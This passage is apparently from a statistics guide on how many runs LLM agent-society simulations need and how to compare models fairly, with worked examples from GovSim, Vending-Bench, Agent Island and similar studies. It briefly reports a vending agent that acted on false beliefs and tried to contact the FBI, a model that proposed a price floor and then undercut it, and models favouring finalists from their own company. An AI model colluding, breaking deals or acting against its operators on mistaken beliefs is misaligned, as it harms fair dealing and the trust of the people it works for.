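
So if δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it. Statisticians call this chance the power. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives the formula.

The Pólya urn that starts with two red balls and one blue has an average final red share of 2/3, and the one that starts with one red and two blue has an average of 1/3. Each share has a variance of 1/18, so σ²/δ² is (1/18) / (1/9) = 1/2. The formula then gives 7.84, which rounds up to eight runs of each urn, and correcting for the small sample raises this to nine. Comparing one run of each urn ranks them wrongly one time in six, while comparing the averages of nine runs does so only about once in a thousand times. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times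 as many runs.

Comparing collapse rates often takes more runs. An all-or-nothing outcome with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). If one model's towns collapse in 30% of runs and another's in 10%, the sum of the two variances, 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, replaces 2σ² in the formula, which gives 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.2², or about 59 runs of each model.

Nobody knows σ before the first runs. After a pilot of five runs, the 95% interval for σ still extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The required number of runs is proportional to σ², so it could be anywhere from a third to eight times the number calculated from the pilot. It is safer to plan with a value of σ above the pilot estimate.

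### A disaster that has not happened yet

Suppose an experimenter simulates a town five times and it never collapses. The ordinary formula gives a collapse rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. A better method is to calculate how high the true rate could be before five runs without a collapse would be very surprising.

If each run collapses with probability *p*, then *n* independent runs all survive with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

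(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is 45% for five runs and about 10% for thirty. With more runs it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean, in standard deviations | Upper bound on the rate of an event that never occurred | Chance of missing an outcome that occurs in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48 | 63% | 73% |
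| 5 | ± 1.24 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | ± 0.72 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | ± 0.37 | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | ± 0.20 | 3% | 0.003% |

The formula also gives the number of runs to plan for. An experimenter needs 29 runs without a collapse to claim with this confidence that a town collapses in fewer than 10% of runs. Claiming fewer than 5% takes 59 such runs, and claiming fewer than 1% takes 299. By the same reasoning, five collapses in five runs show only that the collapse rate is probably above 55%.

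### Survival in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reported survival rates from five runs per scenario. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the agents catch more than half of the fish, the stock shrinks, and below 5 tons it never recovers. A run counts as surviving if the fish last 12 months. Two other scenarios, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river, use the same arithmetic.

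The models are now long out of date, although GovSim remains in use, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). These were the three models that survived most often:

| Model in Piatti and colleagues | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
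| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |

The totals are too close to rank the models. Piatti and colleagues emphasize that even the best model survived in less than 54% of runs. That figure is GPT-4o's 8 of 15, for which the 95% interval is about 27% to 79%. Single cells are even less certain: one survival in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. (These are exact intervals, which statistical software calculates directly from the probabilities of the possible counts. They are more reliable than the standard-error formula when there are few runs.)

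Five runs per scenario can still be enough when the difference between scenarios is extreme. GPT-4-turbo survived in all five fishery runs and in none of the five pasture runs. If the scenario made no difference, only 2 of the 252 possible arrangements of five survivals and five collapses would put all the survivals in the same scenario.

The same result shows why averaging over scenarios can mislead. Piatti and colleagues give GPT-4-turbo's average survival time as 6.6 ± 2.6 months, an interval that treats all 15 runs as one sample. But every fishery run lasted 12 months and every pasture run lasted two. Differences between scenarios account for about 82% of the variation in survival time, so the interval mostly reflects the choice of scenarios rather than luck.

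In another experiment, a greedy newcomer joined four established GPT-4o agents, and survival fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5 of 15. If those were the true rates, an experimenter would need over 90 runs of each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Other measures give better evidence that the newcomer mattered. The agents' average total gain, for example, fell by nearly half. Recording amounts such as total gain, as well as survival, can therefore reduce the number of runs a comparison needs.

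### When runs fall into two groups

Claude-3 Opus survived for an average of 10.2 months in the pasture, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Four of the five runs lasted the full 12 months, so the fifth must have lasted three. A reader given only the mean and standard deviation might instead imagine five runs that ended between about month seven and month twelve.

Qwen-110B's result in the pollution scenario, 3.6 ± 4.2 months, is even stranger, because one standard deviation below the mean is less than zero. The published figures fit only one set of runs: one lasted 12 months, two lasted two months and two lasted one month. Listing all five numbers would have taken no more space, and it would have shown that the society either failed within two months or lasted to the end.

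Backlund and Petersson (2025) found a similar split in *Vending-Bench*, a simulated business with a single main agent. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, orders goods by email and sets prices. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The main score is final net worth, including unsold stock.

Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean net worth, $2,218, but it made a gain in only three of them, and the worst ended at $476. The two runs without a gain can't have ended above the starting $500, so the other three must have averaged at least $3,370. In the shortest run, the agent believed its orders had arrived when they hadn't yet, failed to stock the machine, tried to close the business and eventually tried to contact the FBI.

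OpenAI's o3-mini had a mean net worth of only $907 but increased its net worth in four of the five runs. Sonnet therefore looks better for maximizing average profit and o3-mini for avoiding a loss, but five runs per model are too few to be sure of either ranking.

The worst run is worth showing, but more runs give more chances of a bad one, so the worst of fifty will usually score lower than the worst of five. Backlund and Petersson make this point about their human comparison, in which one person played once, so the worst result was also the average.

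The benchmark's current version simulates a full year. Its headline score is a model's average final bank balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. An average alone doesn't distinguish a model that always earns a modest profit from one that alternates between large profits and bankruptcy. *AutoVend* (2026) also describes a competitive version, the Arena, in which several agents have one machine each.

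In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 finished a competition between three models with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. An event like this can affect every competitor's balance, so the balances from one run are not independent observations.

### What to show besides the average

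With five or ten runs, an experimenter can show the outcome of every run, as a list or a row of dots. With thirty or more, quantiles are also useful. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that a tenth of runs fall below. If runs fall into distinct groups, the experimenter should give the number in each group and describe each group separately. For 20 runs of the invented town, the experimenter might report that all twelve agents died in six runs (a collapse rate of 30%, with an exact 95% interval of 12% to 54%) and all twelve survived in the other 14, and then list the day of each collapse.

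Even a few runs can locate the middle of a distribution. Each run is equally likely to land above or below the median, so five runs all land on the same side only 1 time in 16. The median therefore has a 94% chance of lying between the lowest and highest of the five, whatever the distribution's shape (provided exact ties are rare). But the chance that at least one of the five falls below the 10% quantile is only 41%.

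Estimating the whole shape of the distribution of outcomes takes the most runs. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that, for every value *x* at once, the share of *n* observed runs that ended below *x* differs from the true probability of ending below *x* by at most √(1.84/*n*). This bound is 25 percentage points for 30 runs and 14 for 100, and reducing it to 5 takes about 740 runs. Thirty runs may be enough to reveal two widely separated groups, but not the finer shape of either group.

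A "±" also needs a label stating what it shows. Piatti and colleagues use it for a 95% confidence interval in their main results and for a standard deviation in their detailed results. Backlund and Petersson call their bars "confidence intervals", but the bars show one standard deviation. For five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about a quarter wider than those bars, and for thirty runs it is less than half as wide.

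The number of runs should also appear beside each result. Backlund and Petersson describe five runs per model, but for Gemini 2.0 Pro the mean and minimum are both $273.70, and the mean and minimum units sold are both 118. This suggests that the result comes from a single run.

### A simulated forum with 30 runs

Some researchers now make enough runs to measure the spread. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, note that nearly all studies in a recent review of such simulations reported single runs. They made 30 simulations of a technology forum on Voat, a defunct website similar to Reddit. Each run covered 30 days, and only the seed differed between runs. They then compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum.

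| Measure in Tomašević and colleagues | Simulation, mean and 99% interval | Real forum, mean and 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New threads | 593 (577–610) | 569 (495–642) |
| Comments | 904 (880–927) | 733 (601–865) |
| Daily active users | 37.3 (36.6–38.0) | 32.7 (27.7–37.6) |
| Average toxicity score | 0.143 (0.135–0.151) | 0.119 (0.108–0.129) |

The intervals overlap for threads and active users, but this doesn't show that the simulation matches the forum. Tomašević and colleagues calculated that their design had 80% power only for differences of at least 0.91 standard deviations. The formula for two means gives nearly the same answer with 2.58, the multiplier for 99% confidence, in place of 1.96. For a difference as small as the one observed in threads, the power was only 5%. They therefore describe the overlaps as coarse agreement, not close equivalence.

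The number of threads had a standard deviation of 32 across simulated runs but 146 across real periods, a gap that comparing only the means would not have shown. Some of this gap is expected, because the real forum changed over the years while the simulation always used the same configuration.

Thirty runs gave fairly narrow intervals because the simulation's runs were so alike. The agents had no memory of their own, which removes one way for an early accident to have lasting effects. A simulated town whose agents remember and retaliate may need many more runs for the same precision.

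### Cases that rest on one run

When researchers can't repeat a simulation, they can at least disclose it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, state for each of their seven case studies what they repeated:

| Case in Zhang and colleagues | Repetition |
|---|---|
| Ten classic simulations with language-model agents | 3 runs per model, 10 for the rule-based versions |
| Opinions on social media | 3 runs per scenario |
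| Residential segregation in Chicago | 5 seeds |
| Drug procurement | 1 training seed per task, 1,000 test episodes |
| US consumer confidence and two other regions | 1 run per region |
| US manufacturing index | 1 run |
| German car market | 1 run |

They use single runs because each covers several years of monthly data, and repeating them would exceed a typical research budget. They compare each run's errors with those of other forecasting methods over the same months, rather than measuring the spread between runs. This shows how well one run matched reality, but not whether another run would have done as well.

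For the manufacturing index, a monthly survey of purchasing managers, the simulation's average error over 32 months was 0.892 points, while repeating the previous month's value gave 0.894. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 58.6% of the time, against 51.7% for the market consensus. Those percentages correspond to 17 and 15 correct predictions out of 29, so a rerun could have erased the lead. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lead to the simulated survey because the model can't have memorized data from after its training, but the lead could still be due to chance.

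The budget argument may also be weaker for the manufacturing index than for the other cases. The simulation collected one survey response a month from each of 300 firms from 2015 to mid-2026, or about 41,000 responses. A Chicago run took about 275,000 model calls, and the researchers ran that simulation with five seeds. Unless each survey response took several calls or a much more expensive model, a few more runs of the index should have been affordable.

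In the drug procurement case, the researchers trained the agents' decision rules once per task and then tested them 1,000 times. These tests measure how one trained set of rules performs, but not how much the rules would vary if they were trained again.

### What earlier fields learned about repetition

Researchers had similar problems in older kinds of simulation. In *Controlling for False Negatives in Agent-Based Models* (2017), Secchi and Seri reviewed organizational research that used rule-based agents and found that most studies had too few runs to detect the effects they tested for, while some had more than they needed. Excessive runs waste money and can make a trivial difference statistically significant, which is another reason to choose δ in advance.

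In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the debate was about the random seeds used in training. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like they came from different algorithms.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* and found that conclusions based on averages from a few runs could change under a fuller analysis. They recommended showing intervals, whole distributions and the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This makes it less sensitive to a few extreme scores, which helps when ranking algorithms, but in a safety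 evaluation it can leave out the runs that matter. If a town of twelve agents collapses in 20% of runs and all twelve survive in the rest, the interquartile mean is twelve survivors, because every collapse falls in the discarded lowest quarter.

### Cheaper ways to make more runs

Cost is the usual objection to this many runs, though it does not always rule them out. A Vending-Bench run used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours. Piatti and colleagues estimated that a full GovSim run with GPT-4o cost $5, so the roughly 185 runs needed to test the greedy newcomer's effect on survival would have cost at most $925, less than the $1,500 they spent on the whole study.

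Ending a run as soon as its outcome is certain saves money without losing any information about survival. With open models, a GovSim run took about four hours if it lasted all 12 months, but half an hour if the resource collapsed in the first month.

Other savings change what the runs measure:

- **Shorter runs** miss late collapses and may behave differently from the start. Tomašević and colleagues tested variants of their forum in a 10-day setup, where the average toxicity of the standard version was 0.459, compared with 0.143 in the 30-day runs. The short version also had about five active users a day instead of 37, so length may not have been the only difference. They used it only to learn which settings mattered.
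- **Fewer agents** can change the odds of an outcome. A small pilot of the invented naming game, for example, would overestimate how much the result varies in a large group, where a slight bias nearly always prevails.
- **Cheaper models** may have a different spread. A GovSim run cost about $0.30 with Claude-3 Haiku and $20 with Claude-3 Opus. Haiku's agents destroyed the resource in the first month of every run, so a pilot with Haiku would have suggested that runs don't vary at all. Opus's runs in the pasture ranged from three months to twelve.

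These savings are most useful for finding faults in the program and choosing what to measure. Testing the claim about the full-size town still requires full-size runs.

An experimenter can also use fewer runs by stopping early, but only under a rule fixed in advance. If two models are alike and the experimenter compares them five times as the runs accumulate, stopping at the first difference that passes the usual 5% threshold, the chance of finding a false difference is about 14%. Using a threshold of about 1.6% at each of the five checks brings the overall rate back to 5%, but the experiment then needs a somewhat larger maximum number of runs to have the same power.

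For a dangerous outcome, an experimenter might stop at the first collapse or after 29 runs without one. If the true collapse rate is 30%, it takes about three runs on average to show that the town can collapse. But dividing that one collapse by the number of runs overestimates the rate, giving about 52% on average. To estimate the rate fairly, the experimenter should make a predetermined number of further runs and count only those.

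## Testing whether two models behave differently

Two sets of runs nearly always differ, even if one model produced both. To show that two models behave differently, an experimenter therefore has to show that the gap between them is larger than chance would usually produce. A sound comparison has five steps:

1. Before the first run, choose the outcome, the test, the number of runs and the smallest difference that would matter.
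2. Start both models from the same set of worlds, and alternate their runs.
3. Reduce each run to one value, such as its number of crimes.
4. Compare the two sets of values, with the run as the unit.
5. Report the size of the difference with an interval, alongside any p-value.

A p-value can't replace the interval, because it depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the difference. Suppose a difference of fewer than five crimes per town would not matter. An interval from 8 to 20 crimes means the models differ by enough to matter, and an interval from −2 to 3 means they are alike for practical purposes. An interval from −4 to 25 is inconclusive, and it would be wrong to report it as "no difference" because the true difference could be as large as 25.

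### A permutation test by hand

A permutation test doesn't assume that results follow a bell curve, and with only a few runs it can be done by hand. Suppose three towns run by model A have 4, 6 and 9 thefts, and three run by model B have 8, 13 and 15. B's towns average 12 thefts, almost twice the average of 6.3 in A's towns.

If the choice of model made no difference, the labels "A" and "B" would be arbitrary, and any of the 20 possible sets of three numbers out of the six could equally well have been A's. The six numbers add up to 55, so the gap between the averages depends only on the sum of A's three, which is 19 here. Only two sets give A a sum of 19 or less, 4 + 6 + 9 = 19 and 4 + 6 + 8 = 18. Two more give an equally large or larger gap in the other direction, with A's sum at 36 or 37. So 4 of the 20 sets produce a gap at least as large as the real one, which makes the two-sided p-value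 4/20 = 0.20 and means that a gap this large would be fairly common by chance.

Even if every town of one model has more thefts than every town of the other, the p-value can't fall below 2 divided by the number of arrangements:

| Runs of each model | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
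| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

A permutation test cannot detect a difference between two models from one run of each, because swapping the labels gives a gap of the same size and the p-value is always 1. With three runs of each, the p-value still cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however extreme the results.

The test assumes that the runs are independent and that the two groups differ only in the model used, not in other ways such as the month they were run.

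### Equal averages and very different towns

In an invented example, five towns of model A have 12, 15, 9, 140 and 11 crimes, and five towns of model B have 30, 42, 28, 35 and 51. The means are almost equal, at 37.4 for A and 37.2 for B, but the medians are 12 for A and 35 for B.

A permutation test on the means gives a p-value of 1. The two groups total 187 and 186, and no other arrangement could make them more equal, because the ten numbers add up to 373, which is odd.

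A rank test uses only the order of the values, so the result would be the same if A's worst town had 1,400 crimes instead of 140. The Mann–Whitney test, the most common rank test for two groups, compares every town of A with every town of B. B's town has more crimes in 20 of the 25 pairs. The other five pairs are those that include A's town with 140 crimes. Of the 252 ways to assign the labels, 19 give a difference at least this large in B's direction and 19 give one in A's direction, so the exact p-value is 38/252 = 0.15.

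An experimenter can report that most of B's towns in this experiment had more crime than most of A's, and that one of A's towns had far more than any other. The best estimate is that a random B town has more crime than a random A town 80% of the time. But five runs per model are too few to rule out that both models produce the same distribution of crime.

Although the models' means agree, the data don't show that the models are equally prone to crime. A's mean has a standard error of about 26 crimes, so it is nearly useless as an estimate. The data also don't show that A is more prone to crime waves. There was only one extreme run, and it had to come from one of the models even if both are equally prone to them.

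An interval makes the uncertainty plain. The median of the 25 differences between a town of B and a town of A is 20 crimes. Reversing the rank test gives a 97% interval for the difference, which runs from the third-smallest of the 25 values to the third-largest, or from −105 to +39. (This treats B's distribution as a copy of A's moved up or down, which is doubtful here.)

Unless the program malfunctioned, the town with 140 crimes is a real result, and in a safety evaluation it may be the most important one. If the experimenter discarded it as an outlier, the rank test would give a p-value of 0.016, and they could conclude that B produces more crime. The experimenter must also choose between the mean and the median before seeing the results. The mean is better for measuring total harm, and the median for describing a typical town.

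### Comparing a model with itself

A same-model comparison is a direct way to measure the difference that chance produces. The experimenter runs two sets of simulations with the same configuration and analyzes the sets as if they came from different models.

In *CausalOdyssey*, Chen (2026) in effect made six such comparisons. The program is a chain of four agents that helps diagnose rare diseases, rather than a simulated society. The first agent, the Diagnostician, reorders a list of candidate diseases, and no later agent can change that order. A Verifier then checks the top candidate, an Interrogator proposes a further test, and a Narrator writes a summary.

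Researchers often remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. Chen did this for the last three agents, on 624 patients, with lists of 10 and of 30 candidate diseases. The score was the percentage of patients whose correct disease came first. None of the three agents can affect the order, so removing them should not have changed the score. But it rose by as much as 2.40 percentage points and fell by as much as 1.76, because each rerun called the Diagnostician again at temperature 0.3 and got different answers.

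The largest difference came from removing the Narrator and had a p-value of 0.063. Chen points out that this difference would otherwise look like evidence that the Narrator makes the diagnoses worse. The net figures also leave out most of the variation. In the rerun where the score fell by 1.76 points, or 11 patients, the result changed for 57 patients, but the gains and losses mostly canceled out.

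Chen recommends reporting the spread over reruns of the unchanged program alongside any such result, and checking whether the removed part could have affected the score. The 2.4 points can't be applied to AI towns, though, because one patient's diagnosis doesn't influence the next patient's.

A same-model comparison can also expose faults that a permutation test would miss. An experimenter who plans to test two models through different accounts can first run a batch of one model through each account. If the batches differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the accounts or something else in the procedure. If no fault appears, the runs can count toward that model's results.

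### A control for drift

Some changes happen in every run, whatever the experimenter is testing. Detecting them requires a neutral control, which keeps everything about the experiment except the supposed cause. A same-model comparison can't reveal them, because both sets of runs change in the same way.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied whether markets make AI agents evolve. In each run, 20 agents driven by Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In one market, it lost 500 for each wrong answer, and in the other, it paid one unit for every token it wrote.

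When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" for the replacement. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was told how the market paid.

In the neutral condition there was no money. The program removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. Prompts still changed, but success had no influence on which ones survived. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

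| Condition in Pilgrim and colleagues | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the first market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. The first market therefore gained only 27 points relative to the neutral condition. In the second market, accuracy fell by 27 points from where it started and ended 57 points below the neutral condition. Without the neutral condition, the effect of selection would be overestimated in the first market and underestimated in the second.

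The control also changed a conclusion. Answers grew statistically significantly longer in the market that fined errors, but they also grew in the neutral condition, and the final lengths in the two conditions did not differ significantly. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection, but not the increase in length.

The rise in accuracy in the neutral control was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out drift. The control may also overstate how much drift there was in the market with fines. It replaced two agents per round, while that market replaced 0.74 on average, so the control's prompts were rewritten many more times.

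Pilgrim and colleagues used one value per run because agents inherit their prompts. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all 20 agents in the final population descended from a single founder, so they should not be counted as 20 independent observations. The donor game described earlier also passed rewritten strategies from one generation to the next, but had no neutral control.

### Pairing runs by seed

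If model A and model B both start from world seed 1, then both from seed 2, and so on, the experimenter can subtract the results within each pair. A hard winter or a poor food supply then affects both models and partly cancels out. The gain follows from the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Cov(A, B) is the covariance, which is positive if A tends to do well on the same seeds as B. Suppose each model's number of crimes has a variance of 9 between runs. With unrelated seeds, the covariance is zero and the difference has a variance of 18. If pairing produces a covariance of 6, the variance falls to 18 − 12 = 6, and a third as many runs give the same precision. If the covariance is only 1, the variance is 16, and pairing saves one run in nine.

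The covariance shrinks as the two histories diverge. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains one reason with a simulated epidemic that takes all its random numbers from a single stream. If the experimenter adds a vaccine that has no effect, the program still draws an extra number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, so every later draw shifts. People then recover at different times and infect different contacts, even though the seed is the same.

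Buffalo and colleagues propose solving this by computing each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, such as "agent 4 meets agent 9 on day 12". The event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened before it. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports that aligning the random numbers reduced the number of health simulations needed, in some applications by more than a factor of ten.

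Experimenters can also have both models use the same random numbers to pick tokens. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two identical models answering the same questions. If each model draws its own random numbers, some of their answers will differ, and it may take many answers to establish that the models are equally good. If they share the numbers, they give the same answer to each question. For different models on standard tests, sharing reduced the number of samples needed to compare them by up to 75%.

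That saving probably won't carry over to a long simulation. The method assumes both models have the same token vocabulary, and it saves samples only if the models tend to get the same questions right when they share random numbers. In an AI town, the two models soon receive different prompts, so pairing helps more with outcomes from the first few days than with those at the end.

Pairing also changes the test. If the models do not differ, each pair's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the experimenter compares the real result with the results from every possible combination of signs. With five pairs there are 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. This test therefore needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05, and the smallest p-value with six is 2/64 = 0.031. An unpaired test can get below 0.05 with five runs of each model.

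Pairing runs by seed leaves the average difference between two models unchanged, but it can change how often one model beats the other (the win rate). Suppose chance adds anywhere from 0 to 100 crimes to a town, and model B always adds one more crime than model A. B then has more crime in every pair that shares a seed, but in only slightly more than half of the pairs that don't. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that pairing can even change the order in which win rates rank three or more models. Researchers who publish a win rate should therefore describe how they formed the pairs.

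### A classroom study with mismatched starts

A pair of runs is useful only if both start from the same state. Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, discovered after presenting their first results that many of their pairs did not. They had simulated a class of 20 students who chat, quarrel and confide in one another according to fixed rules. Students under stress could also consult a chatbot, whose prompt gave it one of six styles, such as affirming everything or blaming the student. A seventh condition had no chatbot. The study compares prompts for one model, but comparing models would work the same way.

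All seven 50-day runs should have started from the classroom with seed 42. No student there could be stressed enough to consult anyone on the first day, so the class averages for that day should have been identical, but in five of the runs they were not. Tamai and Dan stopped using those runs to compare styles because a difference could have come from the classroom instead of the chatbot.

Even matching averages would not have proved that the runs started the same way. The researchers swapped how close one student felt to two classmates, and in the run without a chatbot, the swap changed none of the daily averages for 50 days. A safer method is to store the entire starting state and load it for every run.

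Tamai and Dan did this for a new set of seven runs. The runs were identical through day 6 and diverged on day 7, when students first consulted the chatbot. The simulation draws one fewer random number for a student who consults it than for one who doesn't, which shifts all the later draws, much as the vaccine with no effect did.

The new runs were properly matched, but there was still only one per style, so the researchers generated ten classrooms and ran all seven conditions in each. The affirming chatbot lowered the students' self-reliance in all ten, by 0.478 on average on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.445 to 0.510). The p-value was 2/1,024, the smallest possible with ten pairs. In the single classroom, the chatbot that proposed solutions had matched or beaten the condition without a chatbot on all five measures, but over ten classrooms none of its differences had a consistent direction.

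They also repeated the seed-42 classroom with the rule-based random numbers fixed, so that only the language model's replies could vary. In seven versions, average stress with the affirming chatbot ranged from 0.335 to 0.464, compared with 0.485 without a chatbot. The first version had given 0.337, which made the chatbot seem to reduce stress more than it usually did. These reruns varied about as much as the paired differences between classrooms. Much of the variation left after pairing therefore probably arose after day 7, and matching the starts can't remove it.

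Before the extra runs, Tamai and Dan set three requirements for calling a difference robust. It had to be consistent across the ten classrooms, be at least twice the standard deviation of the reruns, and hold when each consultation had only 30% of its usual effect. Nine of 30 differences met all three. The original study's headline result, lower stress with the affirming chatbot, did not. That difference was only 1.6 standard deviations, and it reversed when consultations had the weaker effect.

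### Many outcomes and many models

An experimenter who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference between two identical models. Comparing more models raises the chance of a false positive further, because five models form ten pairs to test.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or below. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. No corrected value may be smaller than the one before it. Pilgrim and colleagues ran 12 tests. The rise in accuracy in their neutral condition had a p-value of 0.039, which would pass the usual threshold on its own. This p-value was the tenth smallest, so they multiplied it by three and got 0.117.

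With few runs, Holm's correction for multiple comparisons can make a significant result impossible. With five runs of each model, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. If the experimenter compares all ten pairs of five models on one outcome, the correction raises this to about 0.08, even if all of one model's towns do worse than all the others'. With six runs of each model, the smallest corrected value is about 0.02, so a significant result is possible. Alternatively, the experimenter can name one main outcome and one main comparison in advance and treat everything else as exploratory.

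The ten classrooms have the same limit. With 30 comparisons, correction raises the smallest possible p-value from 2/1,024 to 0.059, so no difference could pass the 0.05 threshold. Yet 23 of the 30 comparisons had that smallest value, which would hardly ever happen by chance alone. When differences fail to pass after correction only because there are too few pairs, the consistency of the results is better evidence than any single corrected p-value.

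### Ranking models that play against each other

Testing every pair becomes impractical with dozens of models, since 49 models form 1,176 pairs. If the models compete in the same games, the experimenter can instead estimate one skill score per model from all the games together.

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) compared 49 models over 999 games modeled on the television show *Survivor*. Each game had seven randomly chosen models under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talked in private, gave speeches and voted one player out. The eliminated players then chose the winner from the last two.

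Murphy used the Plackett–Luce model, in which a player's probability of winning is its skill divided by the total skill of everyone in the game. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes this model as a generalization of the one behind the Elo ratings used in chess. GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97), and GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10. GPT-5.5 would win 48% of games against six opponents with a skill of 1, but 23% against six copies of GPT-5.2, so a raw win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponents.

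Part of the ranking is still uncertain after 999 games. The estimated probability that GPT-5.2 is more skilled than third-placed GPT-5.3-codex is only 66%. One model played a single game, and its interval runs from 0.02 to 3.35. The method's assumptions alone give an interval from 0.03 to 3.69 before any games, so that game added almost no information about the model's skill.

The skill scores adjust for how strong the opponents are, but not for how particular models treat each other. In games where the two finalists came from different companies, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The preference was strongest for OpenAI's finalists, at 15.7 points. It was 3.7 points for Anthropic's, which could have been chance. GPT-5.5 played in a pool with several other OpenAI models, so part of its lead may come from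 their votes.

Murphy acknowledges that the scoring ignores such effects. The ranking therefore applies to this pool of players, and a model could rank differently in another. An experimenter could check this by replaying the games with a different mix of companies. Similarly, in an AI town with several models, one model's agents may prosper because of who their neighbors are.

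## Model tendencies and the effects of prompts and settings

More runs make a result more precise, but only for the configuration tested. Suppose the invented town collapses in 300 of 1,000 runs. The 95% confidence interval for its collapse rate is then about 27% to 33%. The rate might have been 5% or 60% with differently phrased instructions or another memory format, and the thousand runs provide no evidence about the effect of such changes.

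Runs of the same configuration differ by chance, and averaging over more seeds reduces the effect of that variation. Changing the prompt, memory format, rules or population can shift the whole distribution of outcomes, which more seeds can't correct. To tell the two effects apart, an experimenter has to repeat each configuration as well as vary it. *BiAxisBias* (2026) did both with eight models that answered yes or no to a set of statements. On average, 10.5% of the choices changed at least once across three equivalent wordings, compared with 6.3% across three identical requests, so chance could account for more than half of the apparent effect of wording.

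### One persona in three formats

A seemingly trivial change can have a very large effect on a simulated society. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models from four families play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each run lasted ten rounds, and each condition had 30 runs.

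Every agent's prompt included the same short persona, describing a strategic player that maximizes its own long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list, a fall of 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). With the table, they cooperated about 97% of the time. The list and the table contain the same four instructions, apart from the table's labels, so the instructions' content can't explain the difference in cooperation between them.

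Each model also played against four fixed strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random, and tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points. For the fixed opponents, it gives the average size of the change across all four.

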